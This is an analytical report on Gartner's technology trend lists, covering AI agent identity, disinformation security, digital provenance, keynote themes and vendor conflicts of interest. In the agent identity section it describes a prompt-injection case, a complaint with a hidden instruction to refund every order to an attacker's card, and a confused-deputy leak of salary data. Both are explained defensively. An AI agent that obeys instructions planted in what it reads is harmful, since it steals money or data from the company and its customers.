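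Reports of the forecast differ. In 智东西's version, a third of organizations will be able to fix the most exploitable vulnerabilities within 48 hours by 2030, with people and software working together. In Lee's, organizations that adopt the technology will cut repair time from weeks to 48 hours by 2031. A survey of all organizations could test the 2030 version, but testing the 2031 version requires repair times from adopters. A tool that can install patches across a whole company needs very broad access, so it is a good candidate for the controls in the next entry.

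### AI agent identity

Most companies give each employee an account with fairly fixed access rights. That works badly for an agent that acts for dozens of employees, and developers often give the agent one key that never expires. Anyone who can steer the agent can then use all the access that key grants.

An AI office assistant may have access to salary data because the payroll manager needs it. If an intern asks the assistant about the finance director's pay, the database accepts the assistant's key and returns the answer. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks it. One remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the user are authorized to perform it.

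AI agent identity replaces fixed credentials with access that a policy grants when the agent needs it. It also connects each action to the model, prompt and credentials behind it, as Gibson reports. Companies should treat every agent as a separate entity and name a person who is responsible for it, according to 陶. For the refund agent, this might work as follows:

1. A customer reports a broken lamp, and the agent requests permission to refund that order.
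2. A policy service checks that the order belongs to this customer, that a complaint is open and that the amount is under $100.
3. The service issues a credential that works for one refund on that order and expires after five minutes.
4. The payment system sends the money. A log records the agent, the model version, the prompt, the customer and the employee responsible for the agent.

Suppose the complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund every order from the past month to an attacker's card. An agent with a permanent key might be able to do it, but the temporary credential limits the agent to refunding one lamp. The attacker may still get money for a lamp that never broke, because the policy service can't distinguish a false complaint from a true one. Agent identity limits the damage a manipulated agent can do, while blocking the manipulation is more a job for an AI security platform.

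The controls also work only as well as the policies they enforce. A team tired of rejected refunds could raise the limit from $100 to $10,000, which would bring back much of the old risk. In a multiagent system, every agent has to pass on the identity of the customer it is working for, or the payment agent can't check whose order it is refunding.

Gibson reports a Gartner forecast that abuse of AI agents will be behind 25% of enterprise security breaches by 2028. Gartner blames unmanaged machine privileges and outdated credential practices. It had made the same forecast in its strategic predictions of October 2024, but there it attributed the abuse to outsiders and malicious insiders. Gartner kept the figure at 25% even though agents spread quickly over the next two years.

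The forecast has no baseline, and whether it comes true will depend on what counts as abuse. A criminal might find an agent's key in public code and use it to copy a customer database, without the agent itself doing anything. If such breaches count, 25% may be fairly easy to reach, since criminals were stealing software keys long before companies had agents. If only breaches through a manipulated or misbehaving agent count, 25% by 2028 would be a very large share.

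Investigators could take a random sample of breaches and count only those that couldn't have happened without an agent's action. They would need good logs. When an agent uses an employee's account, the log shows the employee, so companies that don't give agents their own identities will probably blame people for some breaches that agents caused.

Lee also reports Gartner's warning that over half of enterprise AI projects could stall if companies don't solve the identity problem. That's a larger share than the 40% of agent projects Gartner expected companies to cancel for any reason, though the two figures cover different sets of projects.

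### Disinformation security

Disinformation security is technology for checking authenticity, preventing impersonation and tracking harmful false information aimed at an organization. In October 2024, Gartner called it an emerging category. CRN quotes an example from Gartner analyst Dan Ayoub in which an employee receives an email that seems to come from the CEO and requests a payment. The software analyzes the email's content, metadata and origin, and can quarantine it and alert the security team. Tracking is a separate task that involves monitoring news and social media for false stories about a company's products or executives.

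Platforms use content moderation to manage posts on their own services. A company can't delete a false rumor on someone else's platform. It can only notice the rumor early, report it and respond. Ordinary cybersecurity mainly keeps intruders out of computer systems, but a fraudster can succeed without breaking in by persuading an employee who is allowed to make payments.

In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected a scam but then joined a video call and saw what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million. Arup later said the fraud had not compromised its internal systems.

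Moderation and tracking false stories wouldn't have helped in this case, because the criminals showed the fake to only one person. Preventing impersonation is more promising. If Arup had allowed payment instructions only in calls where everyone had signed in with a company account, the strangers would have stood out. Software that checks video for signs of forgery might also have caught them, but in a company with 10,000 video calls a month, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls would raise about 100 false alarms a month. Calling the finance chief back on a known number before sending money would be a cheaper defense.

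Gartner predicted that 50% of enterprises would "begin adopting" products, services or features designed specifically for disinformation security by 2028, up from less than 5% in 2024. CRN reported that 50% "will adopt" them, which is a stronger claim because a company that only tries one feature has begun adopting.

The baseline has the same weakness as the 0% for agentic AI. Email software flagged fake messages from executives well before 2024, and surely more than 5% of enterprises used it. Gartner must have excluded such software to get its figure, even though Ayoub's example is a fake email from a CEO. A useful survey would measure adoption of each function separately, starting with deepfake detection in calls.

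There is better evidence on attacks than on adoption. In Gartner's 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 62% said their organization had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous 12 months. This suggests demand will grow, but companies may respond with staff training and callback rules, which the forecast doesn't count.

### Digital provenance

Gartner's 2026 list includes digital provenance, the ability to check where software, data or media came from, who owns it and whether anyone has altered it. Gartner names three kinds of tools for this: software bills of materials, which list a program's components; attestation databases, which hold signed statements about where something came from; and digital watermarks.

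Provenance and disinformation security overlap in checking authenticity. Provenance tools usually attach evidence to genuine material when someone creates it, whereas a deepfake detector examines suspicious material afterward. At Arup, a signature on genuine video calls would have helped only if staff knew to expect one and refused calls without it. A bill of materials has different uses, such as finding which of a company's programs contain a component with a newly discovered security hole.

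Gartner forecasts that by 2029, organizations that failed to invest adequately in provenance will be "open to sanction risks" that could run into billions of dollars. The forecast could hold even if no sanctions were imposed, because a company can be open to a risk without being fined.

Digital provenance joined Gartner's list for 2026 as disinformation security left it. The idea that one replaced the other is an interpretation, as Gartner doesn't mention disinformation security in its 2026 release. Provenance also covers a lot of ordinary software security and leaves out the tracking of false stories. Digital provenance stayed on the list for only a year. Lee finds no direct successor to it in 2027 and suggests that agent identity and autonomous exposure remediation absorbed it. This makes some sense for agent identity, since its logs record where an action came from.

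## How the lists reach chief information officers and conference keynotes

A CIO can come across the Trends list at a conference, in the trade press, in a free e-book or on a vendor's website. Most CIOs probably see it in some form, but there is much less evidence that it changes what they buy.

### How the 2025 list spread

According to Gartner (2024), Gene Alvarez presented the 2025 list in Orlando on October 21, 2024, the same day as the conference's opening keynote and a session on the CIO's agenda for the coming year. Nick Jones gave the same presentation in Barcelona two weeks later, and Arun Chandrasekaran gave it in Kochi, India, on November 11 (Gartner, 2024).

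The speakers differed across the three cities, but Gartner published takeaways for each in the same sentences, about the same five trends. These included agentic AI and disinformation security but not AI governance platforms, the only entry strictly about governance. In Kochi, governance had a separate session, where Remi Gulzar argued that AI decisions involve IT, risk and data teams, so someone has to assign each decision to the team best placed to answer for it.

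The trade press then spread the list further. CRN's article on the 2025 list included examples from Gartner analysts, such as the fake email from a CEO. But coverage can mix the list with other material from the conference. Cooney's *AI dominates Gartner’s top strategic technology trends for 2026* (2025) opens with the keynote's advice that companies need a dedicated AI leader, which isn't one of the ten trends. Headlines also emphasize some entries over others. Netzwoche's *Gartner nennt KI-Governance und digitale Souveränität als zentrale Technologietrends* (2026) presents AI governance and digital sovereignty as the central trends for 2027, although three of the ten entries are about AI for numbers, speech and the physical world.

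Gartner's e-book *2026 Top Technology Trends* is free, but readers must give their contact and company details to download it, which presumably helps Gartner find new customers.

Vendors pay Gartner to distribute licensed reprints of its longer reports on single trends. Ping Identity's *Gartner® Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* offers the disinformation security report. The company sells software that checks who is logging in, and on the same page it recommends its own e-book on digital identities in financial services. The agentic AI report was available through the news site ITPro, whose *Gartner Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* advertises it with the claim that agents "will dramatically upskill workers and teams".

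A vendor has little reason to pay for a report that would put customers off its product. Vendors are therefore less likely to send CIOs Gartner's forecast that organizations would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects than the line about upskilled workers. The reports that vendors circulate can be overly optimistic even if Gartner's research as a whole is balanced.

### Keynotes and lists from 2022 to 2026

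In October 2022, when AI TRiSM first made the list, Gartner (2022) opened the conference with "Make the Difference", a keynote mainly about leading through deglobalization and economic disruption. Frances Karamouzis also introduced the 2023 list as a response to economic turbulence, so the keynote and the list shared an economic theme rather than a focus on AI governance.

By October 2023, generative AI had become the keynote's main subject. In "We Shape AI, AI Shapes Us", Mary Mesaglio and Don Scheibenreif told over 8,000 CIOs and IT executives that machines were turning from tools into teammates, according to Gartner (2023). They advised each organization to write "lighthouse principles" stating which relationships between people and machines it would accept, and to set rules for using public AI tools. The 2024 list, announced that day, included AI TRiSM and wider access to generative AI.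 The list's announcement can't have prompted the keynote, though, because Gartner (2023) had advertised the talk by title on August 31, more than six weeks earlier.

The keynote matched the list less closely in 2024. "Pacing Yourself in the AI Races" was about how fast to adopt AI. Organizations with modest ambitions, in industries that AI hasn't yet transformed, could go at a steady pace, while others would have to move faster. Gartner's published takeaways from the talk don't mention agents or disinformation, two of the trends Gartner highlighted from its 2025 list the same day.

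The October 2025 keynote, "Walking the Golden Path to Value", was mainly about people and vendors. According to Gartner's summary (2025), Daryl Plummer and Alicia Mullery argued that human readiness was lagging behind the hype about AI readiness. Gartner supported this with a July survey of over 700 CIOs, who expected AI to do 25% of IT work alone by 2030 and people using AI to do the other 75%. CIO Dive reported that the speakers also wanted CIOs to prepare an "AI survival kit" against inaccurate answers and runaway costs. The 2026 list, released the same day, addressed many of the same worries, but through products such as AI security platforms.

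The keynote and the list were closer in 2026 than in any of the previous years. Gartner (2026) scheduled the keynote, "Shaping Momentum", for October 19, the day before the 2027 list. Its message was that AI risk was growing faster than AI value. *AI risk is rising faster than AI value* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Plummer and Kristin Moyer recommended an "AI Central Bank", a virtual body that would coordinate AI decisions, spending and accountability across a company. In Barcelona in November, Plummer compared controls on AI, such as limiting access to models, to the brakes that let a racing car go fast safely (Martins, 2026, *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI*). AI agent identity, a trend on the 2027 list, similarly limits what agents can access, and Alvarez introduced that list with a warning about "unmanaged credential paths" (Gibson, 2026).

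The claim about risk and value rests on what CIOs and IT leaders told Gartner. It is less alarming than it sounds, because a company's net gain from AI can rise even when risk grows faster than value. For example, a company might gain $1 million a year from AI and expect to lose $100,000 a year to AI failures. If a year later the gain is $1.5 million and the expected loss is $200,000, risk has doubled and value has grown by only half, but the net gain has risen from $900,000 to $1.3 million.

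Moyer's main statistic also overstates the problem. She compared the 71% of organizations that expect to deploy agentic AI within 12 months with the 21% that already have governance for it. The 71% almost certainly combines two figures from Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026), the 37% that had already deployed agents and the 34% that planned to within a year. The current gap is therefore between 37% and 21%, or 16 points rather than 50. That is still serious, because it means at least 43% of the organizations with agents had no governance for them.

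The keynote and the list probably have a common origin, rather than one driving the other. Analysts at the same firm prepare both for the same audience, using the same surveys and client questions. Governance was on the list four years before it headlined a keynote, but that doesn't necessarily mean the list leads. The 2023 keynote already included principles and security, and a list with ten places can include a subject long before it is big enough for the main talk.

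### Whether CIOs see the list

Thousands of technology executives attend the conference, but they may not all hear about the trends, because there are many sessions to choose from. Gartner advertised more than 350 for Orlando in 2023. The press, the e-book and the reprints reach many more people, but Gartner's summaries of its CIO surveys don't report how many CIOs have read the list.

Analysts also compete with AI tools as a source of advice. Foundry, a technology media and marketing company, surveyed 269 IT decision-makers for its *CIO Tech Poll* and found that 44% use AI tools to research and evaluate vendors, more than use analyst research, peer recommendations or product demonstrations. This is only indirect evidence about the list, because the question was about choosing vendors rather than deciding which technologies matter. An AI tool may also draw on articles about Gartner's trends,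 so a CIO could absorb the list without knowing it came from Gartner.

### Whether the list changes budgets

Agentic AI rose quickly in Gartner's own CIO surveys after it made the list. The list could not have affected the 2025 survey of 3,186 technology executives in 88 countries, because Gartner (2024) presented the results the day after Alvarez announced the trends. Over 80% planned to spend more on broad areas such as cybersecurity and AI, and Gartner's summary didn't mention agentic AI.

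In May and June 2025, 64% of 2,501 executives planned to deploy agentic AI within 24 months, according to Gartner (2025). A year later, 37% of the 2,002 executives in the survey for 2027 had deployed it. They expected funding for agentic AI to grow by an average of 31.8% in 2027, the fastest of any technology, compared with 3.7% for IT budgets as a whole. In Foundry's poll, 58% of organizations also planned to spend more on agentic AI, so the expected growth isn't limited to Gartner's respondents.

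The list may have influenced CIOs, but other explanations fit the timing at least as well. Agent products came before the entry. AutoGPT, a free program that let a language model pursue a goal in steps, appeared in March 2023. Cognition introduced Devin, an AI software engineer, in March 2024, and Salesforce announced Agentforce in September 2024, a month before the list. Gartner estimated in Barcelona that under 1% of enterprise software applications included agentic AI in 2024, but vendors were already promoting agents heavily and could have persuaded Gartner and CIOs at the same time.

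AI TRiSM is a better test of whether Gartner can move first. Gartner added it to the list on October 17, 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot's release can't explain the choice. Regulation might explain it, since the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and NIST was already drafting its risk framework.

Gartner's early start doesn't seem to have had much effect on CIOs. In June 2023, eight months after AI TRiSM made the list, Gartner surveyed 606 CIOs and technology leaders and found that only 9% of organizations had an AI vision statement and more than a third had no plans to write one. A vision statement isn't part of TRiSM, but it is far easier to produce than a working system for monitoring models.

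Gartner announced disinformation security and agentic AI on the same day, highlighted both in the same three cities and produced a report on each that others gave away. Agentic AI went on to become the fastest-growing item in Gartner's survey, while disinformation security doesn't appear in Gartner's summaries of the 2026 and 2027 surveys. Some companies may well have bought it without Gartner reporting the figure, but the difference suggests that the products, publicity and money behind agents did more to raise spending plans than a place on the list.

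Less heavily promoted advice seems to spread more slowly. *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift* (Torres, 2026) reports that, about eight months after the "Golden Path" keynote on human readiness, only 4% of CIOs planned to redesign jobs for a workforce of people and agents. In the same survey, 73% of enterprises had no plans to write rules on who owns technology and its costs, even though more departments are building their own technology.

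Academic research offers more support for the claim that Gartner has influence, though not for claims about this list in particular. *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016), by the sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, draws on interviews and observation to study Gartner and other analyst firms. It argues that analysts help create markets by naming product categories and deciding which vendors belong in them. A buyer who wants an "AI governance platform" will compare the products that carry that label. Such fieldwork can show how influence works, but it can't measure how much spending would have gone elsewhere without Gartner.

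Ping Wang, an information systems researcher at the University of Maryland, compared press coverage and the IT budgets of 109 large companies over a decade, in a study that Wang (2010) summarizes for managers. Companies that the press associated with fashionable technologies didn't perform better, but they had better reputations and paid their executives more. Companies that invested in these technologies also gained in reputation and executive pay, but their performance fell in the short term.

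MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* reports that when a company's association with fashionable technologies rose by 1%, its reputation score rose by 0.52% the following year, even if it hadn't invested in them. Each $1 million of investment went with an extra 0.66 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That rate can't hold for large sums, because $14 million would add more than the scale's full range of nine points.

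These results suggest a reason to follow the Trends list that has little to do with whether the technologies work. A CIO who presents a plan for agentic AI may impress the board well before any agent saves money. In an earlier article, Wang argued that a concept's popularity in public discussion encourages organizations to adopt the technology behind it. Gartner's list surely adds to that popularity, but so do vendors, journalists and consultants, and the studies don't separate the list's effect from theirs.

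Gartner could probably estimate that share from its own records by comparing candidates that narrowly made the list with those that narrowly missed it. If client inquiries and spending later grew faster for those that made it, the list most likely had an effect of its own.

### Whether the list picks the right technologies

CIOs who follow the list benefit only if Gartner chooses well. The 2023 list, which was early on AI TRiSM, also included the metaverse and superapps. Gartner defined a metaverse as a shared, persistent 3D space that combines physical and digital reality and has its own virtual economy. It predicted that by 2027 over 40% of large organizations would combine Web3 (blockchain-based internet services), augmented-reality maps and digital twins in metaverse projects aimed at increasing revenue.

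This forecast will very probably fail, though its wording leaves room for argument. Many manufacturers use digital twins, which are virtual models of real things such as factories. A factory twin that helps engineers cut waste wouldn't count, because the forecast requires a metaverse project, a combination of technologies and a revenue goal. But someone who counted every digital twin could still reach a high percentage.

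Gartner's superapp forecast will almost certainly miss by a wide margin. A superapp is an app on which other companies can publish small apps of their own, and Gartner predicted that over half of the world's population would use multiple superapps every day by 2027. That is more than four billion people, or roughly two-thirds of the approximately six billion who are online. WeChat, probably the best-known superapp, has about 1.4 billion monthly users, most of them in China. Karamouzis extended the idea to workplace programs such as Microsoft Teams and Slack, but those have only hundreds of millions of users.

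Gartner dropped superapps and the metaverse from the 2024 list, although it still held a session in Kochi in November 2023 on superapps for employees (Gartner, 2023). Part of the metaverse idea returned on the 2025 list as spatial computing, which places physical and digital objects in a shared frame of reference.

Gartner included generative AI on its 2022 list, published in October 2021, but left it off the 2023 list a year later, just before ChatGPT made it the main concern of almost every CIO. The earlier choice was a good one, but a CIO who treated each new list as a replacement for the last would have dropped generative AI at the wrong time.

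### Conflicts of interest

Gartner advises technology buyers and also earns money from vendors through subscriptions, reprints and conferences. In the program for its 2023 Orlando conference, Gartner promised over 140 of its experts and 180 "solution providers". Gartner C-level Communities, which runs events for executives, surveyed 1,100 CIOs about their priorities for 2026. It invited potential sponsors to ask how such findings could help them reach decision-makers.

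Critics can reasonably worry that Gartner has a reason to keep naming new kinds of products, because a new category gives vendors something to launch, reprints to license and eventually a Magic Quadrant to compete in. In its FAQs for the 2027 list, Gartner tells vendors that aligning their products with its trends will leave them better placed to meet customers' needs, and it names AI governance platforms and machine identity as areas for innovation. If vendors follow that advice, their marketing will prompt CIOs to ask Gartner about those products, and Gartner may then cite the inquiries as evidence of a trend.

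Gartner replies that its research is independent and objective and that vendors can't buy favorable coverage. It has an ombudsman's office to handle complaints about bias. Some of its statements do hurt vendors, such as its complaint about agent washing and Plummer's remark to the Barcelona audience that only one in five AI projects succeeds. These count against the idea that Gartner simply promotes whatever vendors sell, but they don't rule out a milder bias toward problems that a company can solve by buying software. A database permission or a rule about calling the finance chief back would be unlikely to make the list.

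Vendors have sued Gartner over its rankings, though not over the Trends list. ZL Technologies, an email archiving company, sued in 2009 over its position in a Magic Quadrant and lost. NetScout, which makes network monitoring software, alleged in another suit that Gartner favored vendors that paid it for services. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in 2020, treating the ranking as opinion protected by the First Amendment. The ruling doesn't establish whether payments affect Gartner's judgment. A similar suit over the Trends list would be even harder to bring, because the list doesn't rank companies, and a vendor whose technology was left off it would struggle to show that Gartner had said anything false about its product.
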